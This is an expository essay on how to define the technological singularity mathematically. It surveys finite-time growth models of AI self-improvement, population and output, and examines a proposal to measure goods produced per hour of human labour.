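# Defining the technological singularity mathematically, and the proposal to use goods produced per hour of human labour

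## What a singularity is in mathematics and what people mean by the technological one

The technological singularity is a supposed event after which people can no longer control or predict change driven by machines. In most accounts, it happens because artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence and helps to design better machines, which speeds up progress everywhere. Writers took the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or stops being well behaved, for example by growing without limit. They rarely specify which function they mean or where its singularity lies. One proposal is to use the quantity of goods produced per hour of human labour, which grows without limit as the hours approach zero.

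The gap matters more than it used to because prominent people now say that the event has begun. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026, though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn also reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agree that it has arrived, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places humanity only in its "foothills". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), reject both the claim that it has arrived and the idea that the term is fuzzy. They define it as machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, and they argue that current systems do not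 qualify because a finished model learns nothing from what it does. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, counts AI's contribution to its own development among the signs that the singularity is here in *Import AI 477* (2026). They are all judging much the same systems, and much of their disagreement is about what would count as a singularity.

### Where a function breaks down

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, compares the function 1/(1 − t), which has a singularity at t = 1, with 2^t, which grows exponentially but has no singularity.

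| t | 1/(1 − t) | 2^t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 1 | undefined | 2 |

The function 1/(1 − t) exceeds any given number, however large, before t reaches 1. Mathematicians call this kind of growth divergence. At t = 1 the function has no value, because the formula would require dividing by zero. The exponential 2^t also gets very big, reaching 31 digits by t = 100, but it has a finite value at every date.

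Doubling times show the same contrast. As the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten explains in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a quantity that grows at 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years, however large it has become. A literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero. The function 1/(1 − t) first doubles after half a unit of time, then after a further quarter, then after an eighth. These intervals add up to exactly one, so the value doubles infinitely many times before t = 1. Shrinking intervals alone do not guarantee a singularity. The function 2^(t²) doubles at t = 1, again at about 1.41 and again at about 1.73, but it is finite at every date because the intervals between its doublings have an infinite sum.

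A function can have a singularity without diverging. For example, the absolute value of t is finite everywhere but has a corner at t = 0, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. A singularity can also occur in a variable other than time. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force between two point masses grows without limit as the distance between them goes to zero.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg uses gravity to argue that a singularity in a physical theory marks the edge of the region where the theory applies. Nobody concludes from Newton's formula that infinite forces exist. He expects the same of growth models, where an infinite value probably means that some factor left out of the equations takes over near the singularity. A model with a singularity can therefore still describe growth well until close to that point, and defining the technological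 singularity by divergence does not imply that anything actually becomes infinite.

### How the word came into use

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He gave no quantity, equation or date.

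"Essential singularity" is a technical term for a point near which a function of a complex variable comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, finite or infinite. For example, e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at z = 0. If von Neumann meant the phrase technically, it suggests wild unpredictability more than a curve shooting upwards. One sentence of paraphrase is not enough to tell whether he did, or even whether the phrase was his or Ulam's.

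I. J. Good, a British mathematician, described a mechanism in 1965 that he called an "intelligence explosion". He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

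The argument describes a feedback loop but does not specify its speed. Walsh points out that a system could improve itself forever and still make little progress. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and gains a half in the first round of redesign, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. Its intelligence keeps rising but never exceeds 2. Good's premises allow self-improvement to lead to a ceiling, exponential growth or divergence, depending on how much each round adds and how long it takes.

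The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) combined Good's intelligence explosion with von Neumann's term "singularity" in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in large networks, through close links between people and machines, or by biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because at that point "our old models must be discarded". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would only get a glut of technical riches. Vinge described the growth as "an exponential runaway", although an exponential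 function has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the technological singularity to its widest audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which placed the event around 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually by going to infinity, and identifies Kurzweil's function as the rate of progress. But Kurzweil bases his forecast on the "law of accelerating returns", which is an exponential trend, so his rate of progress is enormous in 2045 but still finite, as it is at every later date.

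### Nine claims under one name

Sandberg went through the literature and found nine meanings of "technological singularity", some of which overlap.

| Meaning | What it claims | Proponents named by Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, Smart |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Flake |
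| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates an intelligence greater than the human one | Singularity Institute |
| E. Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows anyone to foresee the future | Vinge |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
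| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it stops speeding up and starts slowing down | Modis |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in a finite time | Few, if any |

Infinite progress is the only meaning that, as worded, describes a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg could find hardly anyone who supported it. The inflexion point is nearly the opposite, since the S-shaped curve is smooth throughout and the singularity is the moment when growth starts to slow. The prediction horizon describes what observers know rather than a growing quantity, so two observers with different knowledge could place it at different times.

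Sandberg complains that the name has led people to assume that every version involves an infinity, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He has a point, since an argument that nothing real can become infinite refutes meaning I but not the intelligence explosion. But the confusion also helps the idea. There is plenty of evidence for accelerating change, and because the same word also covers a rupture in history, that evidence can seem to support a rupture too. Sandberg notes that even Vinge's essay uses several of the meanings.

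### Exponentials and discarded models

Walsh objects that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. He calls this a quibble, but it has some force, because an exponential curve has no special moment. Moving ten units along 2^t multiplies every value by 1,024 but leaves the curve's shape unchanged, so the past looks flat and the future steep from every point on it. Altman says nearly the same in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he describes exponential progress as "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and as one smooth curve. That may accurately describe living through rapid change, but it gives no reason to place a singularity in 2026 rather than 1926.

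Vinge's phrase about discarding our models ties the singularity to a failure of prediction and does not mention growth. Blake Elias, who thinks the term imprecise and unhelpful, grants that a singularity is a reason to give up a model, because the model makes no prediction where the function has no value. But scientists give up models for many other reasons, such as finding a model that predicts better, a case that the old one gets badly wrong, or a simpler explanation that covers more ground. Having to discard a model is therefore a much weaker condition than having a singularity, and taken alone it would count many unexpected financial crises as singularities.

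### What a definition has to supply

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad says that a claim about the singularity must do three things: specify a quantity, assert that its growth will accelerate, and assert that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He follows a 2012 volume of essays edited by Eden and colleagues in this definition. Thorstad chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents as his quantity and argues that the growth assumptions are badly supported.

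His scheme fits exponential growth as well as divergence if "accelerated" means that the amount added each year rises, since under exponential growth the percentage added each year stays the same. The discontinuity in his third component is a break in the course of events, after which the fate of humanity depends on how people and machines interact, so it need not be mathematical. A definition that keeps the mathematical sense of "singularity" also needs a named quantity, a variable it depends on, a point at which the function breaks down, a way to measure the quantity, and a match between the breakdown and the event that people care about.

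Most existing accounts name some quantity, if only "progress", and assume without discussion that the variable is time. They usually don't specify the point of breakdown. Altman's gradual version is an example. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that if the transformation begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal, each new capability can pass for another sign that the singularity has arrived. No observation could then count against the claim that it has.

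Whether a quantity appears to explode can depend on the scale used to measure it. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence depends entirely on the scale. Scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grow exponentially, but their logarithms to base 2 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which grow linearly. Taking logarithms does not remove divergence, since the logarithm of 1/(1 − t) still grows without limit as t approaches 1. But replacing each value x with x/(1 + x), which puts all positive values between 0 and 1, turns 1/(1 − t) into 1/(2 − t), which smoothly reaches 1 at t = 1. Anyone who defines a singularity by divergence therefore needs a reason to prefer the scale on which the quantity diverges. That reason is hard to give for intelligence, because there is no agreed unit. Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but he asks for clarification when its advocates claim that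 machine intelligence has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years.

A divergence can be precise and measurable without being important. The number of kilometres a car has driven, divided by the litres of fuel left in its tank, diverges as the fuel reaches exactly zero, but running out of fuel isn't a turning point in history. Any ratio can be made to diverge by letting its denominator go to zero, so a definition based on goods produced per hour of human labour also has to show that something important is lost as the hours of labour approach zero.

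Economic quantities have better units than intelligence does. Labour productivity is output divided by the hours of labour that went into it, so a bakery that turns 30 hours of work into 600 loaves has a productivity of 20 loaves an hour. Statisticians calculate this for whole economies by using prices to add up goods and services as different as bread and haircuts. A production function gives the output obtainable from given amounts of inputs, such as labour, machines and technical knowledge. In one that Sandberg reviews, output depends on knowledge multiplied by labour, raised to a power below one, so doubling the workforce raises output without doubling it.

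## Definitions in which a quantity becomes infinite at a date

The main alternatives to a definition based on labour keep time as the variable. In these definitions, the technological singularity is the date on which a quantity, such as world population, economic output or the capability of AI systems, becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Most models that have one assume that the quantity's percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows.

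### The equation behind the date

Let x be the quantity, t the time in years, and k and ε two constants, with k above zero. The standard equation is

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε)

where dx/dt is the amount by which x grows per year. Dividing by x gives the proportional growth rate, kx^ε. If ε is zero, this rate is always k and x grows exponentially. If ε is above zero, the rate rises with x.

To solve the equation, put everything that contains x on one side, which gives x^(−1−ε) dx = k dt. Then add up both sides from the start, when x has the value x0, to time t. The result is (x0^(−ε) − x^(−ε))/ε = kt, which rearranges to

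x(t) = (x0^(−ε) − εkt)^(−1/ε)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at T = 1/(εk·x0^ε). Because the bracket is raised to a negative power, x grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero, so T is the date of the singularity.

With ε = 1, k = 0.1 and x0 = 1, the solution is 1/(1 − 0.1t) and T is ten years.

| Year | ε = 1 | Exponential with the same k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.65 |
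| 9 | 10 | 2.46 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2.69 |
| 10 | undefined | 2.72 |

Both quantities start growing at 10 per cent a year. The exponential keeps growing at that rate. The other, whose graph is a hyperbola, is growing at 100 per cent a year when it reaches 10 and 1,000 per cent a year when it reaches 100.

Any positive ε, however small, produces a date at which x becomes infinite. With ε = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, T is 100 years. After ten years x is 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential, a gap that errors in the data could easily hide. After fifty years x is 1,024, compared with 148 for the exponential. So a short record may not be enough to show whether there is a singularity.

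Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the same thing in terms of doublings, using a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … adds up to 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years. The first fifteen doublings take all but the last 64 minutes of that time, and infinitely many more occur in those 64 minutes.

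The roboticist Hans Moravec modelled a similar process in 1999. He assumed that the speed of the world's computers, V, rises exponentially with the world's knowledge, W, so that V = e^W. As long as people do the research, knowledge grows at a constant rate and computer speed grows exponentially, roughly as it had for decades. Once computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, so dW/dt = e^W. Starting from W = 0, the solution is W = −ln(1 − t) and V = 1/(1 − t), and both become infinite at t = 1. Ord recounts that Moravec later found that a much weaker link between knowledge and speed was enough. There is still a singularity if speed rises with the square of knowledge, but growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge.

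### The date set for world population

The best-known date of this kind is Friday, 13 November 2026, which has just passed. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois gave it as the day world population would become infinite, in a paper published in *Science* in November 1960.

Biologists usually assume that growth slows as a population gets denser, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different, since they can communicate and cooperate, and a larger population may be better at overcoming the hazards of its environment. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with a power of the population. That is the equation above with population as x. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years and got

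N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the calendar year. This corresponds to an ε of about 1.01. The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7 per cent. By their reckoning, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The decimal .87 in the predicted date falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The exact day, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

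At first the formula was fairly accurate. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were roughly 3 billion, and 4.7 billion for July 1987, when world population passed 5 billion according to BRF's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. But the doubling time in the formula is always about half the time left until the singularity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. For 1 January 2026 the formula gives 205 billion. On 13 November, when the formula gives an infinite population, Gibbs put the actual population at just over 8 billion.

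The assumption about growth rates had failed long before. Shendruk notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was then. Cohen says the assumption failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The formula also fails when run backwards, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

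Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected something to hold the population within bounds. The paper's last section supports this reading. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to keep the population constant, and calculates that this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. It would therefore be unfair to treat the equation as a failed prophecy. The episode is still awkward for defining a singularity, because the equation fitted two thousand years of data and named a date, yet population growth departed from the equation within a few decades.

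### What fitting a hyperbola assumes

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did something similar for gross world product, the total output of the world economy. His 2020 model uses estimates going back to 10,000 BC and adds random shocks, so it gives a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. The result also has some theoretical support, because some economic theories allow a growth explosion of this kind. But here too the model fits the recent past badly. The equation requires the growth rate to rise, yet world output has grown more slowly in percentage terms since the early 1970s than in the two decades before.

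Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, applied the method to AI, more or less as a joke but with real data. The blog post uses five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models
- the number of tokens (fragments of words) that a dollar buys
- the time between releases of leading models
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI
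- the share of computer code that AI writes

Pedersen fitted a hyperbola of the form k/(T − t) + c to each of five measures, with T as the date of the singularity. For four of them, the fit kept improving as T moved further into the future. A hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line, so these four measures did not indicate a date. Only the number of papers had a best fit at a finite T, which fell on a Tuesday in 2034. When Pedersen removed that series, the estimated date moved to the edge of the range searched.

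Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is exploding. The one curve that bends reasonably supports the claim about excitement, but the claim about constant improvement is doubtful. Pedersen took logarithms of the tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth. Test scores and shares of code cannot exceed 100 per cent, so neither could become infinite, and the series on code had only two data points.

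A more basic problem is the choice of curve. Pedersen rejected exponentials because the post needed "a function that hits infinity at a finite time". With that requirement, the data can influence the predicted date of the singularity but have little effect on whether one is predicted. Suppose a quantity grows exactly exponentially, with k = 0.1, and its values at years 0, 5 and 10 are 1, 1.65 and 2.72. A hyperbola of Pedersen's form passes exactly through all three points and becomes infinite at about year 25.4, when the real quantity is about 12.7 and still growing exponentially. Finding the best-fitting date among hyperbolas is therefore no evidence against an exponential, and Pedersen never compared the two for the series that produced the date.

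Von Foerster and Roodman estimated the exponent from the data instead of fixing it, but a change in the exponent can be offset by a change in the date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post about the population formula, points out that a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power in the formula is 1.17 instead of 0.99. The stated margin of five and a half years covers errors in the numbers, but not the larger uncertainty about whether one equation holds from antiquity until the singularity.

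### The time it takes to improve

Ord examines what would make the capability of self-improving AI become infinite in a finite time, and concludes that this is harder to achieve than the standard equation suggests. He first lets the growth rate be any function f(A) of an AI system's capability, A. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time to reach infinity is the integral ∫ dA/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. There is a singularity if this total is finite. For f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, it is exactly one year.

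For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, so A stays finite at every date even though it grows faster than any exponential. The solution is the starting level raised to the power e^t. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and a number with 45 digits after five. Multiplying f(A) by log log A makes growth faster still without creating a singularity, and more factors of this kind can be added indefinitely. Ord concedes that this class of functions is narrow, because they all lie between A itself and A raised to any power above one.

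His second step makes the class much wider. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so that each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds. A system helps to design its successor, which somebody must train before it can contribute to the next design. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to capability A. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. The continuous version becomes infinite after one year. With yearly rounds, capability never becomes infinite, however much each round adds, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each one adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length, even one second.

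A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time per round must shrink towards zero fast enough for the sum to be finite. If the nth round takes 1/n years, a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4, and the total has no upper limit. If it takes 1/n² years, all the rounds together take about 1.64 years. The only other requirement is that capability eventually exceeds every bound, which very modest gains can achieve. For example, if rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and each adds 1 to a capability that starts at 1, capability becomes infinite at the end of the year, but thirty seconds earlier it is only 21.

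Doubling times also shrink to zero in the example with yearly rounds, but this does not prove there is a singularity, just as it did not for 2^(t²). Ord makes the same point about growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after.

Ord's examples of rounds of improvement range in length from decades (replacing the most advanced method of printing chips) through months (improving the main training of a model) to seconds (rewriting the software that a model runs inside). The fast rounds improve only a small part of the system, and their gains would soon run out if everything else stayed the same. He thinks it very unlikely that the length of a round can approach zero. If it levels off and each round still multiplies capability by a constant factor, growth becomes exponential, though perhaps very fast.

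An improvement needs some minimum time before it can help to produce another, and this minimum rules out divergence even if many groups improve AI at once in overlapping rounds. The overlap would make progress look smooth from outside, so the continuous equation may be a good approximation while rounds are still getting shorter. Ord stresses that the argument offers little reassurance about safety. Speeding up research tenfold would pack a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

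### Two formal definitions

Two papers explicitly define the technological singularity in this way. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong version because people disagree about how to measure human intelligence, and a quantity that diverges will exceed whatever level they assign to it.

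In his basic model, human engineers improve AI at a constant percentage rate, doubling it every 18 months. Once AI matches the engineers, it replaces them, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA². If people start out 100 times ahead, machines catch up after about 10 years, and A becomes infinite about 2.2 years later. An advantage of the model is that a tenfold error in the human lead moves the date by only about five years. A weakness of the strong definition is that the singularity comes after the event most people would consider important, which is machines overtaking their designers in year 10.

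Kendiukhov also adds random fluctuations to the model. With one choice of settings, the model diverges after 25 periods without noise, while simulated runs with noise took from about 25 to 200 periods, and some had not diverged when the simulation stopped at 200. He also finds that strong fluctuations can make hyperbolic growth look exponential.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) counts it as a singularity if capability goes to infinity at a finite date, or if capability approaches a finite level while its rate of growth becomes unbounded. The function 1 − √(1 − t) is an example of the second kind. At t = 0.99 its value is 0.9 and its slope is 5; at t = 0.9999 its value is 0.99 and its slope is 50. As t approaches 1, the value approaches 1 and the slope goes to infinity. Kendiukhov's strong definition would not count this function as a singularity.

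The two papers largely agree on the conditions for infinite capability, because both rely on the integral that Ord uses. Kendiukhov says that the integral is finite if growth rises faster than A^(1+s) for some positive s. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since A(log A)² grows more slowly and still produces a singularity. Jafari and colleagues use upper and lower bounds on growth, so they don't need to know the exact equation. If capability I grows at least as fast as aI^p, with p above 1, it diverges no later than I0^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)), where I0 is its starting level. This is the formula for T with p in place of 1 + ε. Capability cannot diverge in finite time if growth stays below a bounded factor times a function for which the integral is infinite.

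They also propose a unit for capability, which few others do. It is based on the ratio of a system's error on a set of benchmark tasks to the lowest error achievable, and capability rises by one unit each time this ratio falls by a factor of about 2.7. If the lowest error really is the lowest, the ratio cannot fall below 1, so a system that starts with ten times the minimum error can gain at most 2.3 units (the natural logarithm of 10). Capability cannot become infinite on this scale, so theorems about divergence do not apply to it and only the second kind of singularity is possible.

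Neither paper includes a minimum generation time. Both base their main conditions on continuous equations, and Jafari and colleagues get their equations by letting the interval between updates shrink to zero. If Ord is right about generation times, conditions of this kind are too easy to satisfy.

### Whether physics rules it out

Storing and processing information takes matter and energy, and nothing travels faster than light. The region a civilisation can draw on therefore grows at most like the volume of an expanding sphere, which rises with the cube of time. On this argument, anything that depends on the amount of matter in use must in the long run grow no faster than a cubic, and probably more slowly, since most of space is nearly empty. It would then be impossible for computing power to become infinite at a date, or for exponential growth to continue forever.

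The usual reply is that nobody expected an infinity. Sandberg and Ord both treat a singularity in a model as a sign that some factor missing from the equations must become dominant before the date. Kendiukhov regards it as marking a change of regime, and even Pedersen writes that it "means the model breaks".

This defends the models but weakens the date as a definition. If the equation stops being true before T, nothing need happen at T. The important change comes earlier, when the missing factor becomes dominant, and the equation gives only the latest time that could happen. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the world population formula began to lose accuracy around 1993, 33 years before the predicted infinity. The missing factor was a fall in birth rates, which made the future less dramatic than the formula predicted. A definition can avoid this problem by requiring only accelerating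 growth, as the economist William Nordhaus does in his tests for an economic singularity, but it then no longer uses "singularity" in the mathematical sense.

The objection from physical limits is also too broad. Jafari and colleagues show that a cap on electrical power rules out divergence only if the capability gained per unit of computing effort doesn't rise too steeply with capability. And some quantities can become infinite without anything physical doing so. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a common engineering measure of reliability. A machine that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right fails once in 1,000. For a machine that gets 100 per cent right, the average number of tasks per failure has no finite value. Nothing in physics forbids that, because the measure is a ratio that diverges when its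 denominator, the number of failures, goes to zero.

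## The proposal: goods produced per hour of human labour

The proposal to define the technological singularity through labour uses a ratio that behaves much like the mean time between failures. Let Y be the quantity of goods an economy produces in some period, and H the hours that people work to produce them. Output per human hour is

q = Y/H

and the singularity is the point where H reaches zero. Nothing physical has to become infinite there. Machines only have to go on producing goods as people stop working.

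If Y never falls below some positive level c, then q exceeds any number M, however large, once H is below c/M. For example, if c is 50 goods, q passes a million goods an hour once people work less than 0.18 seconds in the period. At H = 0, q is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

The proposal has no known author. Something close to it appears in a reader's comment under *Can growth continue*, the transcript of a short talk from 2022. The reader argued that robots and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work people do) would make labour productivity infinite, because capital would no longer need workers. Anyone who expects labour productivity to have a finite limit must therefore expect that nobody will ever build such machines. The comment does not mention a singularity.

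Another reader replied that division by zero is undefined, and that very little labour is not the same as none. The first reader agreed to treat the infinity as a limit, and gave the example of someone paid for the one second it takes to press the start button. If the machines then make 100 goods, q is 360,000 goods an hour, which is still finite. The second reader also pointed out that making a margarita without moon dust gives infinite "moon dust efficiency", which doesn't show that moon dust is useful for making margaritas. Similarly, a high q doesn't show that labour is useful. But every economy so far has needed labour, while margaritas have never needed moon dust, so an economy that stopped needing labour would have changed in an important way.

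The ratio provides most of what a mathematical definition needs. It has a quantity, a variable, a point of breakdown and a unit, goods per hour. Statistical offices already publish a version of it. Labour productivity also appears in writing about the singularity. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil's main economic ideas include the claims that incomes grow mostly because labour productivity does, and that labour productivity grows mostly because technology improves. Kurzweil nevertheless defines his singularity by the pace of technological change.

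Choosing labour also avoids having to measure intelligence. Machines that make everything people want without human help would bring q to its singularity even if they were not very intelligent. A superintelligent system that only proved theorems would hardly affect q. Vinge would have objected that this is only his glut of technical riches, without the superhuman intelligence. The proposal is about whether producing that glut still takes people.

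### Output without labour

The floor on Y matters because output may collapse as people stop working. How far it falls depends on how well machines can replace labour. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when producers can more easily swap one input for the other. The table shows three economies, each with 100 machines that do not improve. Each economy makes 100 goods with 100 hours of labour.

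| Hours of labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Y = 100, q = 1 | Y = 100, q = 1 | Y = 100, q = 1 |
| 1 | Y = 1.98, q = 1.98 | Y = 10, q = 10 | Y = 30.25, q = 30.25 |
| 0.01 | Y = 0.02, q = 2.00 | Y = 1, q = 100 | Y = 25.5, q = 2,550 |
| approaching 0 | Y falls to 0, q rises to 2 | Y falls to 0, q diverges | Y falls to 25, q diverges |

With K for the number of machines, the three production functions are 2KH/(K + H), √(KH) and ((√K + √H)/2)².

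At an elasticity of 0.5, the machines are nearly useless without people, so output falls to zero as hours of labour do, and q never exceeds 2. At an elasticity of 1, q grows without limit even though output is also falling towards zero. By the time q has risen a hundredfold, output has fallen by 99 per cent. Nobody would want to call that a technological singularity, so the definition must include a floor under Y. Only the economy with an elasticity of 2 meets this definition, because its machines can make 25 goods on their own.

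Some published models include this possibility. Barkan (2024) describes a firm that can choose between an old technology, which needs labour and capital, and an automation technology, which needs only capital. The productivity of the automation technology starts at zero and increases. At first the firm can produce nothing without workers, but it can produce something once that productivity rises above zero.

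*Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024) arrives at a similar condition in a model of industries that supply one another. Here "singularity" refers to a matrix being singular, which means it has no inverse, much as zero has no reciprocal. What the paper calls a positive singularity can occur only if a finite amount of some other commodity can completely replace labour, the primary factor of production. This condition rules out the first two economies in the table and allows the third.

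### Three paths for the hours

The formula has a singularity at H = 0, but whether and when an economy reaches that point depends on how the hours of labour change over time. Suppose an economy makes 100 goods a year and people start by working 100 hours a year, so that q starts at 1. The machines improve just enough to keep output constant as the hours fall. The table gives q for three ways the hours might fall.

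| Year | Hours halve every year | Hours fall by 10 every year | Hours halve until they reach 1, then stay there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,024 | undefined | 100 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | undefined | 100 |

If the hours halve every year, q doubles every year and is finite at every date. Walsh's objection to calling exponential growth a singularity applies here too. By year 20 people work at a rate of a third of a second a year, which is practically nothing, but there is still no singularity. If the hours stop falling once they reach 1, q rises no higher than 100.

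If the hours fall in a straight line, they reach zero in year 10, and q = 1/(1 − 0.1t) diverges there. This is the same hyperbola that the standard growth equation gives with ε = 1 and k = 0.1. In that equation, growth feeds back on itself because the growth rate rises with the quantity. Here there is no feedback, since output is flat and people work ten fewer hours each year, as they might under a long series of agreements to shorten the working week. Hyperbolic growth in output per hour is therefore not evidence that machines are improving themselves.

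As long as output is finite, a singularity can occur at a particular date only if the hours of labour reach zero on that date. Faster growth in output is not enough, because if output rose tenfold every year while the hours halved, q would rise twentyfold every year but always remain finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a parallel result, that larger improvements never make the curve vertical if each one takes some minimum time.

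The size of q is a poor guide to how close the singularity is, and hours worked are a better one. In year 9, q is 512 on the path that never reaches a singularity and 10 on the path that reaches one a year later. The second path overtakes the first only about three and a half days before the end of year 10. Annual statistics would also hide most of the rise in q. On the straight-line path, people work 15 hours in the ninth year and 5 in the tenth, so the published figures for output per hour would be 6.7, then 20, then a blank.

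Yano and Furukawa (2020), in *Economic Black Holes and Labor Singularities*, model both kinds of outcome in one framework. They assume that AI replicates itself and grows faster than the workforce. The economy makes a range of intermediate products, from those where AI has the greatest advantage over people to those where it has the least. As AI becomes more abundant, it takes over the production of one after another.

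In Yano and Furukawa's basic model, displaced workers crowd into the remaining products. Everybody has a job at every date. All workers would end up making the single most labour-friendly product, which Yano and Furukawa call an economic black hole, only in the infinitely distant future. The number of workers per remaining product grows without bound over time, but H does not fall, so q is finite at every date.

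Yano and Furukawa then add congestion, meaning that workers beyond a certain number per product add nothing to output. The total number of jobs is now that number multiplied by the fraction of products that people still make. AI takes over the last product at a finite date, and they call the resulting loss of all jobs a labour singularity. They do not define it by output per hour, but q diverges at that date because AI continues to produce as human labour falls to zero.

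I would not lean on the model for a forecast.

 

The result depends on wages not falling far enough for firms to hire the unemployed. In a market without frictions, unemployed workers would offer to work for less, and an hour of their labour would still increase the output of any product that was not yet congested, so some firm would presumably hire them.

### The average hour, the last hour and the wage

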